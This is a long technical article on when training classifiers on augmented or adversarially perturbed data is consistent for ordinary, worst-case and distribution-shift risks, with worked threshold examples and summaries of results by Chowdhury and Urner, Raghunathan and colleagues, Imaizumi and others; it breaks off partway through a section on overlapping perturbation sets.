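# When training on augmented data yields a robust classifier: consistency conditions and their limits

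## What does it mean for training on augmented data to be consistent?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples. An engineer with ten thousand labelled photographs of animals might add rotated, cropped and darkened versions of each one, keeping the label "cat" on every version of a cat photograph. Most people do this to improve accuracy on new photographs of the same sort. Some also want the model to give the right answer after an attacker, a cheap camera or a move to another hospital has altered the input. Training with that aim is called robust training. The copies can be chosen at random or, in adversarial training, by searching for the ones the model handles worst.

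Training a model on altered copies of the data minimises a quantity that may not be the one the user cares about. Statisticians call a procedure consistent if the risk of the classifier it learns, measured by the user's intended objective, approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows.

### Classifiers, risk and training losses

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image or a medical note, and returns a label. We model each input and its correct label y as a random draw from an unknown distribution. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The ordinary risk of f is its expected 0-1 loss on unaltered inputs, which is the probability that f mislabels a new example.

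The two classes are − and +, and η(x) is the probability that an input x belongs to class +. Predicting the more likely class at x minimizes the probability of error, which is then min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). A Bayes classifier makes this prediction at every input. It has the lowest possible ordinary risk, which is zero only when the input determines the label.

Since η is unknown, a learner has to use the sample instead. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss on the n training examples from some family of candidates. With the 0-1 loss, this means minimising the number of errors. Frank (2025) explains in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that this is difficult because the derivative of the loss is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent, the standard method of training, has no slope to follow.

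Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss. The model outputs a real-valued score f(x), positive for class + and negative for class −. With the labels y coded as +1 and −1, the surrogate φ(y·f(x)) falls as the score moves towards the correct sign. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), is a common choice. After training, the classifier uses only the sign of the score to predict the class. The surrogate risk is the expected value of φ, and a low surrogate risk is useful only if it leads to a low error rate.

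### Three objectives for altered inputs

An augmentation distribution A(x′ | x) is the rule the training program uses to draw an altered copy x′ of an input x, for example by rotating it by a random angle of up to ten degrees or by adding uniform noise. The copy inherits the original's label. An augmentation is label-preserving if the copy and the original have the same correct label, and this can fail in ordinary cases. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) mentions handwritten digits, where a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

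The augmented risk is the expected loss when a random copy replaces each input:

augmented risk of f = E over (x, y) of E over x′ ~ A(x′ | x) of loss(f(x′), y)

Training on random copies minimises an estimate of this quantity, computed by averaging over a finite sample of examples and a finite number of copies of each example.

A user worried about attackers has another quantity in mind. Let the perturbation set B(x) contain every altered input that an attacker or the environment may put in place of x. Often it is a ball of radius ε around x. The worst-case risk is the expected loss when the most harmful member of the set replaces each input:

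worst-case risk of f = E over (x, y) of sup over x′ in B(x) of loss(f(x′), y)

Here "sup" is the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. Much of the literature calls the worst-case risk the adversarial risk, and a classifier that minimises it is robust-optimal. The worst-case risk is at least as large as the ordinary risk if the perturbation set B(x) includes x itself. It is also at least as large as the augmented risk if every copy that A can produce lies inside B(x), because an average cannot exceed a maximum. An augmentation distribution has coverage if it gives positive probability to every region of the perturbation set.

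A third kind of user expects the whole data distribution to change. The worst-environment risk is the largest expected error over a stated family of test distributions:

worst-environment risk of f = max over Q in the family of E over (x, y) ~ Q of loss(f(x), y)

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies clinical notes whose writing style reveals which caregiver wrote them. If one caregiver sees most of the patients with a certain condition, a classifier can learn to diagnose the condition from the style, and it will then fail at a hospital that assigns patients differently. The paper considers a family of distributions in which the link between caregiver and condition varies freely while everything else stays fixed. Its augmentation rewrites each note in the style of every caregiver. If the rewriting were perfect, the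 augmented risk would equal the ordinary risk under a distribution where caregiver and condition are unrelated.

The same augmentation code could serve any of these purposes, so we can judge whether it is consistent only after specifying the risk.

### An example with two points

Suppose the input is either −1 or +1, each with probability 1/2, where −1 always belongs to class − and +1 always belongs to class +. An attacker may shift an input by at most ε = 0.5, so the perturbation set of −1 runs from −1.5 to −0.5, and that of +1 from 0.5 to 1.5. Each candidate classifier has a threshold t and predicts + for inputs above t and − for the rest.

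Take t = 0.8. Both −1 and +1 fall on their correct sides, so the ordinary risk is 0. Now let the augmentation distribution be uniform on the perturbation set. Copies of −1 never reach the threshold. Copies of +1 fall between 0.5 and 0.8 with probability 0.3, and the classifier mislabels those, so the augmented risk is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. An attacker need not leave it to chance and can shift +1 to 0.6 every time. Class + makes up half of the data, which puts the worst-case risk at 0.5. Other thresholds work out in the same way:

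| Threshold t | Ordinary risk | Augmented risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Training on the two unaltered points gives a learner no reason to prefer t = 0 to t = 0.8. Every threshold from −1 up to 1 has zero ordinary risk, and a learner that picked one of them at random would end up with a robust classifier half of the time. Uniform augmentation removes the ambiguity. A threshold a little above 0.5 or below −0.5 has an augmented risk of half the distance by which it oversteps. Only thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5 are left with zero augmented risk, and those have zero worst-case risk as well. (With ε = 1.2 the two perturbation sets would overlap, and this agreement would fail.)

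The end point t = 0.5 is a small exception. That classifier mislabels exactly one input within the attacker's reach, x′ = 0.5. A uniform draw hits that number with probability zero, but an attacker can choose it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes in general between the supremum, which counts every perturbation, and the essential supremum, which ignores any set of perturbations with probability zero and is the most that random copies can reveal.

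### Consistency through minimising sequences

A sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, … is a minimising sequence for a risk if the risk of f_k approaches its lowest possible value as k grows. Training on one objective is consistent for a target risk, on a given data distribution, if every minimising sequence for the training objective is also a minimising sequence for the target. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) calls a loss consistent if this holds for every data distribution. The lowest possible value is taken over all measurable classifiers, so a model family too small to contain a good classifier can fail to approach it even when training is consistent.

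Consistency is defined using sequences of classifiers, although comparing minimisers would be simpler. One reason is that a minimiser may not exist. When an input's label is certain, the exponential loss exp(−y·f(x)) keeps falling as y·f(x) grows, so no finite score minimises it. In practice, training also stops before reaching the minimum, so it matters how classifiers behave as they approach it.

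The two-point example shows why this matters. The thresholds t = 0.5 + 1/k have augmented risk 1/(2k), which tends to zero, so they form a minimising sequence for the augmented risk. But their worst-case risk is 0.5 for every k. By the strict definition, uniform augmentation is therefore not consistent for the worst-case risk even on this easy problem, although the minimisers of the two risks agree except at an end point.

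For thresholds the failure is mild, since t = 0.5 + 1/k still withstands every shift smaller than 0.5 − 1/k. Some theorems therefore include a tolerance γ, so that the learned classifier faces attacks within a radius r but is compared with the best classifier for the slightly larger radius (1+γ)r. With r = 0.4 and γ = 0.25, the thresholds in the sequence have zero worst-case risk once k exceeds 10. This tolerance could still be insufficient for a richer family of classifiers. A classifier that is right everywhere except on a sliver of width w around 0.9 has an augmented risk of only w/2, but an attacker with radius 0.4 finds the sliver every time.

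Consistency for a procedure that learns from samples has to be defined in terms of probability. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) call a learning algorithm consistent in the ordinary sense if, for any margin and any confidence level below 100%, a large enough sample brings its accuracy within that margin of the Bayes classifier's with that confidence. Their robust version replaces accuracy with one minus the worst-case risk. It also allows a tolerance, because a finite sample may not locate the boundary exactly when the classes are only just far enough apart.

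They also show that an algorithm can be consistent for the ordinary risk but not for the worst-case risk. In their example, class + is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 0.25 and class − over those from 0.5 to 1, each class has half of the probability, and the attacker's radius is 0.1. A histogram classifier cuts the line into cells, keeps halving any cell that holds too many training points, and predicts the majority label in each. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives a point, so it keeps the default label, −. The ordinary risk tends to zero, but an attacker can push every input between 0.15 and 0.25 into the empty cell. The worst-case risk therefore stays at 0.2 with any amount of data, although a threshold at 0.375 would bring it to zero.

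Consistency describes what a training procedure approaches as the sample grows, whereas a benchmark score describes one trained model on one test set, usually under ordinary risk. A consistent procedure can do badly on a small sample. It can also do badly however large the sample, if the classes overlap so much under attack that even the robust-optimal classifier has a high risk. A gain on one objective also need not carry over to another. In *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, raising the share of augmented examples step by step from none to all, and then attacked the trained models. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, lowered the ordinary test error but gave the highest error under attack of the methods they compared. Images from a generative model hardly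 changed the test error and gave the lowest error under attack. Flips, crops and rotations did well on both measures. These results show that the two errors don't always fall together, but they come from one architecture and one data set, which is too little to rank the methods in general.

"Consistency" has another meaning in machine learning. Consistency regularisation penalises a model for treating an example and its augmented copies differently. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, apply the penalty to a model's internal representations of images. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train language models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a leading question. A model that gives every input the same answer satisfies such a penalty perfectly,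 so Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend combining it with an ordinary loss to rule out trivial solutions.

### Where the chain can break

The training program can fail to minimize the intended risk in three ways, and more data fixes only one of them.

The objective may have the wrong minimiser. Even with unlimited data and exact minimisation of the 0-1 loss, the learner gets the wrong classifier if the augmented risk and the intended risk are lowest in different places. In the two-point example, augmenting with noise of at most 0.2 would give the threshold t = 0.7 zero augmented risk, but an attacker with radius 0.5 defeats that threshold on half of the data, because the augmentation doesn't cover the attacker's full range. Copies that change the correct answer also shift the minimiser. If the danger is that the classifier relies on a caregiver's style, adding random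 spelling mistakes to the notes doesn't remove the false clue in that style. One candidate for a better source of copies is the least favourable distribution, which is the permitted altered data distribution whose best classifier has the highest risk.

Minimizing the surrogate risk may not minimize the classification risk. For ordinary risk, the conditions for consistency are lenient. A convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative derivative there, a theorem that Frank takes from Bartlett and colleagues. The logistic loss meets this condition. For worst-case risk, no convex loss is consistent on every data distribution, because of scores close to zero. Scores of +0.001 and −0.001 have almost the same logistic loss but give opposite labels, so an attacker who can move inputs from one to the other causes an error each time while barely changing the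 surrogate risk. Frank considers the known counterexample fairly atypical, and for data with a density she gives a condition under which convex losses are consistent.

The sample or the number of copies may be too small. Suppose the learner in the two-point example draws nine uniform copies of +1. The lowest copy lies on average at 0.6, so a threshold of 0.55 will often separate all the training copies and still fail under attack. More copies narrow this gap but never close it. Bouyahia and colleagues divide the difference between a model's ordinary risk and its training loss on the copies into three parts, which come from the change of distribution under augmentation, the finite number of examples, and the finite number of copies. Enough examples and copies can shrink the last two parts, but the first remains. It is the problem of the wrong objective again, here with ordinary risk as the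 target. No part comes from the surrogate loss, because their analysis uses a single loss throughout.

Even a very accurate estimate of the data distribution can give a misleading worst-case risk under attack. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally likely classes at three points in the plane, where an attacker who can move each point up to a fixed distance can just bring all of them to the origin. The lowest achievable worst-case risk is 2/3, since the classifier can only guess among the three classes. If the third point moves outwards by any distance, however small, the attacker can no longer bring it to meet the others, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. Kim and Kwon avoid such jumps by assuming that the penalty for an attack rises smoothly with distance, and under that assumption they prove that the excess worst-case risk shrinks to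 zero as the sample grows.

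## When do the ordinary and the robust objective favour the same classifier?

In the two-point example, the threshold t = 0 minimised both the ordinary risk and the worst-case risk. When one classifier minimises both, training against an attacker loses no accuracy, given unlimited data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds whenever the best predictor gives a single answer throughout each perturbation set. The paper also shows that a learner with little data can still lose accuracy.

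### The invariance condition

In regression the label y is a number, and the loss is usually the squared error (f(x) − y)². Suppose that y = g(x) + noise, where the noise averages zero at every x. Then g, the true regression function, has the lowest possible ordinary risk. The invariance condition requires g to be constant on every perturbation set:

g(x′) = g(x) for every input x and every x′ in B(x)

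If the condition holds, g has the lowest possible worst-case risk too. An attacker who moves x within B(x) does not change the prediction of g, so the worst-case risk of g equals its ordinary risk. For any other predictor f, the worst-case risk is at least the ordinary risk, since B(x) includes x. And no f has a lower ordinary risk than g. Putting these together:

worst-case risk of f ≥ ordinary risk of f ≥ ordinary risk of g = worst-case risk of g

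Classification requires only that the most likely label stay the same within B(x), even if the label probabilities vary. For example, an attacker might move an input from a point where class + has probability 0.9 to one where it has probability 0.6. A Bayes classifier predicts + at both points. Under this weaker condition, the same inequalities hold for the 0-1 loss.

The inequalities also apply to classifiers that nearly reach the minimum. Under invariance the lowest worst-case risk equals the lowest ordinary risk, so a classifier whose worst-case risk is 0.01 above that value has an ordinary risk at most 0.01 above it. Every minimising sequence for the worst-case risk is therefore a minimising sequence for the ordinary risk, and worst-case training with the 0-1 loss is consistent for both. This can fail with a surrogate loss. Ordinary training has no such guarantee for the worst-case risk,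 as the threshold t = 0.8 in the two-point example showed.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) shows that, for two classes and balls of radius r, the lowest ordinary risk and the lowest worst-case risk are equal only if some Bayes classifier is constant on the ball around almost every input. Suppose every Bayes classifier changes its label within distance r of each input in a set with positive probability. An attacker can force an error at each of those inputs whatever the true label is, so the worst-case loss there is 1. Without an attack, a Bayes classifier errs there at most half the time. The lowest worst-case risk is therefore strictly higher than the lowest ordinary risk.

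### Harm in small samples

Tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph do not alter what it shows, so Raghunathan and colleagues expect invariance to hold for the usual attacks on images. Adversarial training nevertheless lowered accuracy on unaltered images. They reported these figures for CIFAR-10 in 2019, taking the last row from work by Carmon and colleagues:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy under attack |
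|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained model classified every training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one did so even under attack. The network was therefore flexible enough to meet both objectives on the training images, so the lost accuracy must have come from how it generalised to new ones.

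Raghunathan and colleagues built a regression problem that a computer can solve exactly, which rules out trouble with optimising a neural network. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers from 0 up to some limit, but with a small probability an input lies slightly to the left or right of a whole number. The true function rounds the input to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase. Each perturbation set consists of a whole number and the two points just beside it. The true function is constant on every such set, so invariance holds. The learner fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with a penalty for bending.

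A straight line through the whole numbers fits almost all of the data. Ordinary training on a small sample finds this line, which is also right at whole numbers missing from the sample. Adversarial training pushes the curve to be flat around each sampled whole number and to climb in between. This curve fits the sampled steps but extrapolates badly to the others. The first five steps carry most of the probability and each later one has at most 1%, so a sample of 40 misses any given later step at least two-thirds of the time. At n = 40, the adversarially trained curve was a staircase that predicted poorly on new data. At n = 25,000, the sample covered every step, and the adversarially trained curve was close to the true function and had a lower test error than the ordinary one.

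Raghunathan and colleagues also tried random augmentation, which adds points sampled from the perturbation sets instead of the worst points. In small samples, the test error was again higher than that of ordinary training, because the invariant function in this problem is complicated. In a second version of the problem, they made the true function flat, so that a straight line satisfies invariance. Adversarial training had a lower test error than ordinary training at every sample size in this version, because it averaged out some of the noise in the labels.

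Their remedy, robust self-training, requires more inputs but no more labels. The learner trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label additional inputs, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. On the staircase, the straight line supplies good labels for the steps that the labelled sample missed. With 1,000 unlabelled points, the ordinary test error was close to that of ordinary training, and the error under attack was lower than with either other method. The remedy works only if the ordinary model labels most of the additional inputs correctly, which the design of the staircase ensures.

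The evidence from images is weaker. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the subset grew, and Raghunathan and colleagues expected that enough data would close it. That was an extrapolation, since the gap was still 7.9 percentage points on the full data set. Self-training recovered 2.4 of those points, but it also used a different form of adversarial training, so the unlabelled images may not account for all of that gain. In 2025, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* still described robust accuracy as much worse than its authors believe possible, even on fairly simple data sets and for fairly small perturbations.

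### When the attacker can reach the other class

If the classes touch or overlap, some inputs lie within the attacker's reach of the Bayes classifier's boundary, and invariance fails. A classifier's margin area at radius r contains every input within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. Chowdhury and Urner measure the extent of the failure by the margin rate Φ(r), the probability that an input falls in the margin area of a Bayes classifier. Since Bayes classifiers can differ where there are no data, they choose the one that gives each such point the label of the nearer class.

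The theorem bounds the conflict between the two objectives by the margin rate Φ(r). If Φ(r) is at most *a*, the Bayes classifier's worst-case risk is within *a* of the lowest possible, and the ordinary risk of any robust-optimal classifier is within *a* of the Bayes risk. The first bound holds because an attacker can add errors to the Bayes classifier only in its margin area, so its worst-case risk is at most the Bayes risk plus *a*, and no classifier has a worst-case risk below the Bayes risk. The second follows because a robust-optimal classifier's worst-case risk is no higher than the Bayes classifier's, and its ordinary risk cannot exceed its worst-case risk. If the input determines the label, the Bayes classifier and the robust-optimal classifier also disagree on at most a fraction *a* of the data.

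Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the label is + from 0.5 upwards, and r = 0.05. The margin rate is 0.1. The threshold t = 0.5 has a worst-case risk of 0.1, the lowest possible, because no classifier can protect two inputs of opposite classes that lie less than 0.1 apart. Every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 has the same worst-case risk, although their ordinary risks range from 0 to 0.05. The objectives share a minimiser here, but worst-case training may not find it. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives more examples of robust-optimal classifiers with different ordinary risks, and suggests that choosing carefully among them might reduce the trade-off.

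A slightly larger radius can make the theorem useless. With one point at −1 and one at +1, the margin rate jumps from 0 to 1 once r exceeds 1. At r = 1.2 the lowest worst-case risk is 0.5. A classifier that predicts + everywhere attains it and disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of the data. Chowdhury and Urner use a similar construction to argue that a radius just above the safe range makes the two optimal classifiers disagree on half of the probability mass. But at r = 1.2 the threshold t = 0.2 also has a worst-case risk of 0.5, and it labels both points correctly. A robust-optimal classifier has to mislabel one of the points only when r exceeds 2, the distance between them.

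With noisy labels, two classifiers can have similar risks and still disagree on half of the data. Chowdhury and Urner spread the inputs evenly over two upright rectangles, each one unit wide and two units tall, with a gap of two units between them. Let class + have probability 0.55 in the upper half of each rectangle and 0.45 in the lower half. The Bayes classifier separates the upper halves from the lower halves and has an ordinary risk of 0.45. An attacker with radius 0.1 can force an error on the tenth of the data nearest the dividing line, which raises the worst-case risk to 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505. A classifier that predicts + on the right-hand rectangle and − on the left-hand one has an ordinary risk of 0.5. Its boundary runs through the empty gap, out of the attacker's reach, so its worst-case risk is also 0.5, slightly lower than that of the Bayes classifier. Below a radius of about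 0.091, the Bayes classifier is better on both objectives.

### Regression

Invariance is a much stronger requirement in regression, because any slope in the true function violates it. Adversarial training for regression usually minimises the average of the largest value of (f(x′) − y)² over x′ in B(x), which moves the input but keeps the label fixed. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, proves that this method can be inconsistent for the true function g. For some choice of g, noise, input distribution and radius, the mean squared distance between the learned function and g stays above a positive constant with probability at least 1/2 for every sample size of three or more. The result does not depend on the network's architecture, and Imaizumi notes that other kinds of model have the same problem.

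A straight line shows how the bias arises. Let the inputs be uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, let g(x) = x, and let the noise be +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. An attacker may shift each input by up to 0.05. For a line of slope a between 0 and 1 through the origin, the worst-case risk is

(0.5 + 0.05a)² + (1 − a)²/12

The second term measures how far the line departs from g. It is tiny when the slope a is just below 1, whereas the first term falls in proportion to any small reduction in slope, so flattening the line slightly always lowers their sum. The minimum is at a slope of about 0.68. More data will not change this minimum, because the formula already averages over the whole distribution.

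Whether this counts as a failure depends on the objective. Among straight lines, 0.68 is the correct slope for a user who expects an attacker to misreport x while the true label stays the same, but the wrong one for a user who wants to know g. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, find that the best achievable worst-case error is of the order of the ordinary error plus the largest change in g that a perturbation can cause, and that more data cannot reduce the second part. Pang et al. (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose changing the objective by replacing the requirement that a model's output stay constant around x with local equivariance, under which the output should change as the correct answer changes.

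Imaizumi's correction also changes the label when the input is perturbed. Before adversarial training, a simpler method, such as averaging the labels of the nearest training points, produces an estimate Ŷ(x′) of g(x′) at every point x′. Training then minimises the average, over the training points x, of the largest value of (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))² for x′ in B(x). If Ŷ is accurate, this loss is close to zero at f = g, so flattening f no longer reduces the loss. Imaizumi proves that the network then converges uniformly to g, meaning that its largest error over all inputs tends to zero. The theorem assumes that g is continuous, that the inputs have a density bounded away from zero on a cube, that the network has a suitable size, and that Ŷ converges uniformly to g.

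The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which requires a consistent estimate of g before the network is trained. The adversarial search is still useful for finding narrow spikes in the fitted function. A spike has little effect on the ordinary least-squares loss if few training points fall on it, but the search finds it from every training point within the radius. In simulations with functions of one, two and seven variables, the largest error of the corrected method nearly always fell as the sample grew. The uncorrected method sometimes did just as well, so the bias is not always large.

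### Letting the radius follow the data

If the classes lie close together in one region and far apart in another, no single radius suits both regions. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points in the plane. On the left, two points of opposite classes lie 0.2 apart, so no classifier can protect both beyond a radius of 0.1. On the right, two points of opposite classes lie 1.1 apart, so a classifier can protect both up to a radius of 0.55. Training with a radius of 0.1 may put the boundary only 0.1 away from one of the right-hand points, because a wider margin there would not lower the worst-case risk at that radius.

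They therefore propose a separate radius for each training point. Let ρ be the distance from a training point to the nearest one with a different label. They draw the copies uniformly from a ball of radius cρ around the point, with c at most 1/2. Balls with different labels cannot overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between their centres.

Chowdhury and Urner prove that this augmentation with c = 1/2 preserves the consistency of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training point. They assume that the inputs lie in a unit cube and that each input has only one possible label. The theorem concerns the ordinary risk, which tends to zero.

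The proof uses the margin rate. Choose r so that Φ(r) is at most some small a, and divide the cube into cells of diameter r/3. With enough data, almost all of the probability lies in cells that contain a training point. Take a new input x and a training point u in the same cell. If u has a different label from x, then x is in the margin area. Suppose instead that u has the same label as x but the classifier gets x wrong. Then a ball with the wrong label, centred on some training point v, comes within r/3 of x and so within 2r/3 of u. The ball's radius is at most half the distance from u to v, so it is at most 2r/3. Then v lies within r/3 + 2r/3 = r of x, and x is again in the margin area, which has probability at most a.

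In this argument, the training data are the whole balls. Chowdhury and Urner state that the argument works equally well with any number of random copies. This follows immediately if the original points stay in the training set, but their definition excludes those points, so a copy of u can be well away from x.

They also conjecture that any learner that is consistent for the ordinary risk remains consistent on data augmented in this way. Standard consistency proofs assume independent training examples, but the copies of a point depend on one another and on the neighbour that set their radius. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) again proves only the nearest-neighbour case, and the wider conjecture still appears to be open. Noisy labels are another difficulty, because where both labels occur, the nearest point with the opposite label gets closer as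 the sample grows, so the balls shrink and the augmentation gradually disappears.

Chowdhury and Urner trained small neural networks on five artificial and six real data sets, using c = 2/3, which is more than the theorem allows. On all eleven data sets, the adaptive radius gave the lowest ordinary error or came within 0.001 of it. With a fixed radius, the error depended more on the value chosen. On one artificial data set, it was 0.071 with a radius of 0.1 and 0.208 with a radius of 2, compared with 0.038 for the adaptive radius.

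Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) independently arrived at a similar ideal in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. Their neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever there are data, and gives every other point the label of the nearest place with data. They define a region around each input x, containing the points that are closer to x than to any place where the other class is at least as likely. If attacks stay inside these regions, the classifier is as accurate under attack as the Bayes classifier is without one. No equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input.

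A learner is neighbourhood consistent if its accuracy under such attacks approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. The definition shrinks the regions slightly, so that for any chosen factor κ below 1, a point belongs to the region of x only if its distance to x is less than κ times its distance to the other class. Neighbourhood consistency is a stronger condition than ordinary consistency. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k closest training points, is consistent for the ordinary risk if k grows without limit while k/n tends to zero. For neighbourhood consistency, k must also grow faster than log n. A few places where the vote is wrong by chance hardly affect the ordinary risk, but an attacker can seek them out, so the vote has to be right throughout each region. Histogram classifiers also fail to be neighbourhood consistent, again because of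 their empty cells.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel classifiers, which weight training points by their distance from the input, on artificial data with 20% label noise. The one that met their conditions approached the best possible accuracy under attack, 0.8. The other had good ordinary accuracy, but its accuracy under attack fell as the regions grew. Each result comes from only three trials of 20 test points.

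### The case for a fixed radius

An attacker's power usually does not depend on the distance between the classes. If a forger can alter each pixel by a certain amount, the user needs to know the risk from changes of that size, including for images close to the other class. Under an adaptive requirement, a classifier barely has to be robust around those images. A fixed radius is also easier to test, since anyone can attack a model within distance r of each test input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions depend on the data distribution, which is unknown in practice. They could approximate the regions in their experiment only because they had designed the distribution.

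A small fixed radius also reduces accuracy only slightly if the data are well behaved. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the region where a robust-optimal classifier predicts + and the region where the Bayes classifier does. In any bounded part of the input space, each point of either region is at most a constant times r from the other region if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √r if the boundary has corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to r^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d dimensions. For d = 100 and r = 0.01, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is 0.96, compared with 0.1 for √r and 0.01 for r.

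The one-dimensional case shows why the shift is proportional to r. The Bayes boundary lies where the two class densities, each weighted by how common the class is, are equal. Under attack, the best boundary lies where the weighted density of one class a distance r to one side equals that of the other class a distance r to the other side. If the weighted densities vary smoothly and cross at an angle, this moves the boundary by an amount proportional to r. In higher dimensions, the curvature of the boundary adds a correction of the same order.

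The theorem applies to classifiers of any shape. It assumes that the combined density is positive everywhere, that the class densities are continuous and vary smoothly near the boundary, and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Morris and colleagues prove the same bounds, with high probability, for the classifier that minimises the worst-case error on a finite sample, although the required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension. The constants depend on the data distribution, so a user cannot determine from the theorem alone how small r has to be. The two-rectangle example, where a radius of 0.1 was already too large, falls outside the theorem's assumptions because the class densities jump at the boundary.

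## What does training on random perturbations converge to?

If a learner replaces each training example (x, y) with one randomly perturbed copy (x′, y), the copies are independent draws from the distribution of augmented data. Fitting a classifier to them is ordinary training on that distribution, so with enough data and a suitable family of classifiers, the learner approaches the lowest augmented risk.

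The Bayes classifier of the augmented data attains this minimum. At each point z it compares how densely the copies of the two classes land there:

predict + at z if P(+) · q₊(z) > P(−) · q₋(z)

Here P(+) is the fraction of the data in class +, and q₊ is the density of the copies of that class's members. P(−) and q₋ are defined the same way for class −.

### When no perturbation sets collide

Suppose that some classifier has zero worst-case risk and that the copies of x always lie in B(x). That classifier also has zero augmented risk, so any minimiser f of the augmented risk does too. Since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if almost all of them are zero, f mislabels a random copy with probability zero for almost every example x. Under coverage, f cannot be wrong on an open part of B(x), such as a small ball, because copies land in every such part with positive probability.

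The remaining errors form sets too thin to contain a ball, such as a single point or a curve in the plane. If f takes the sign of a continuous score, these errors can occur only where the score is exactly zero, because a score with the wrong sign at one point also has the wrong sign nearby. In the two-point example, the threshold t = 0.5 gives a score of zero at x′ = 0.5. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) prove in *It begins with a boundary* that one can always repair such errors by changing the classifier on a set where copies land with probability zero. Uniform copies from open balls meet their conditions.

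### A bound for classifiers that are nearly right

Training only approaches the minimum, so a bound for small positive values of the augmented risk is more useful. Suppose there is a number c > 0 such that any candidate classifier that errs anywhere in B(x) errs on at least a fraction c of the copies of x. If an attacker can force an error at x, the worst-case loss is 1 and the share of mislabelled copies is at least c. If not, the worst-case loss is 0. In both cases the worst-case loss is at most the share of mislabelled copies divided by c. Averaging over the data gives

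augmented risk ≤ worst-case risk ≤ augmented risk / c

where the first inequality again needs copies that stay inside B(x). If the augmented risk tends to zero, so does the worst-case risk.

The bound gives a weaker guarantee if the lowest possible risks are above zero. Let f minimise the augmented risk and let g minimise the worst-case risk. The worst-case risk of f is at most its augmented risk divided by c. The augmented risk of f is no higher than that of g, which is no higher than the worst-case risk of g. So the worst-case risk of f is at most 1/c times the lowest possible worst-case risk.

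For thresholds on a line, no such c exists if copies and attacks have the same radius, because a threshold can cut an arbitrarily thin piece off the end of B(x). A tolerance, where the attacker's radius is smaller than that of the copies, solves this. If the copies are uniform within 0.5 of x and the attacker reaches only 0.4, any threshold the attacker can cross leaves at least a tenth of the copies on the wrong side, so c = 0.1. The threshold t = 0.6 in the two-point example attains the bound, with an augmented risk of 0.05 and a worst-case risk of 0.5. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) uses a related condition. Every error within the attacker's reach must belong to a small ball of errors, which may extend into a larger perturbation set. The paper shows that classifiers with a flat boundary satisfy this condition.

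The fraction c becomes tiny in high dimensions. If a flat boundary lies at distance 0.4 from x and copies are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around x, the part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a ball of radius 0.3. That part therefore contains at most a fraction 0.6^d of the copies in d dimensions. For d = 100 this is less than 10⁻²², so the worst-case risk can be 1 even when the augmented risk is far too small to measure.

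### When the perturbation sets overlap

In the two-point example with ε = 1.2, the perturbation set of −1 runs from −2.2 to 0.2 and that of +1 from −0.2 to 2.2. The lowest worst-case risk is 1/2.

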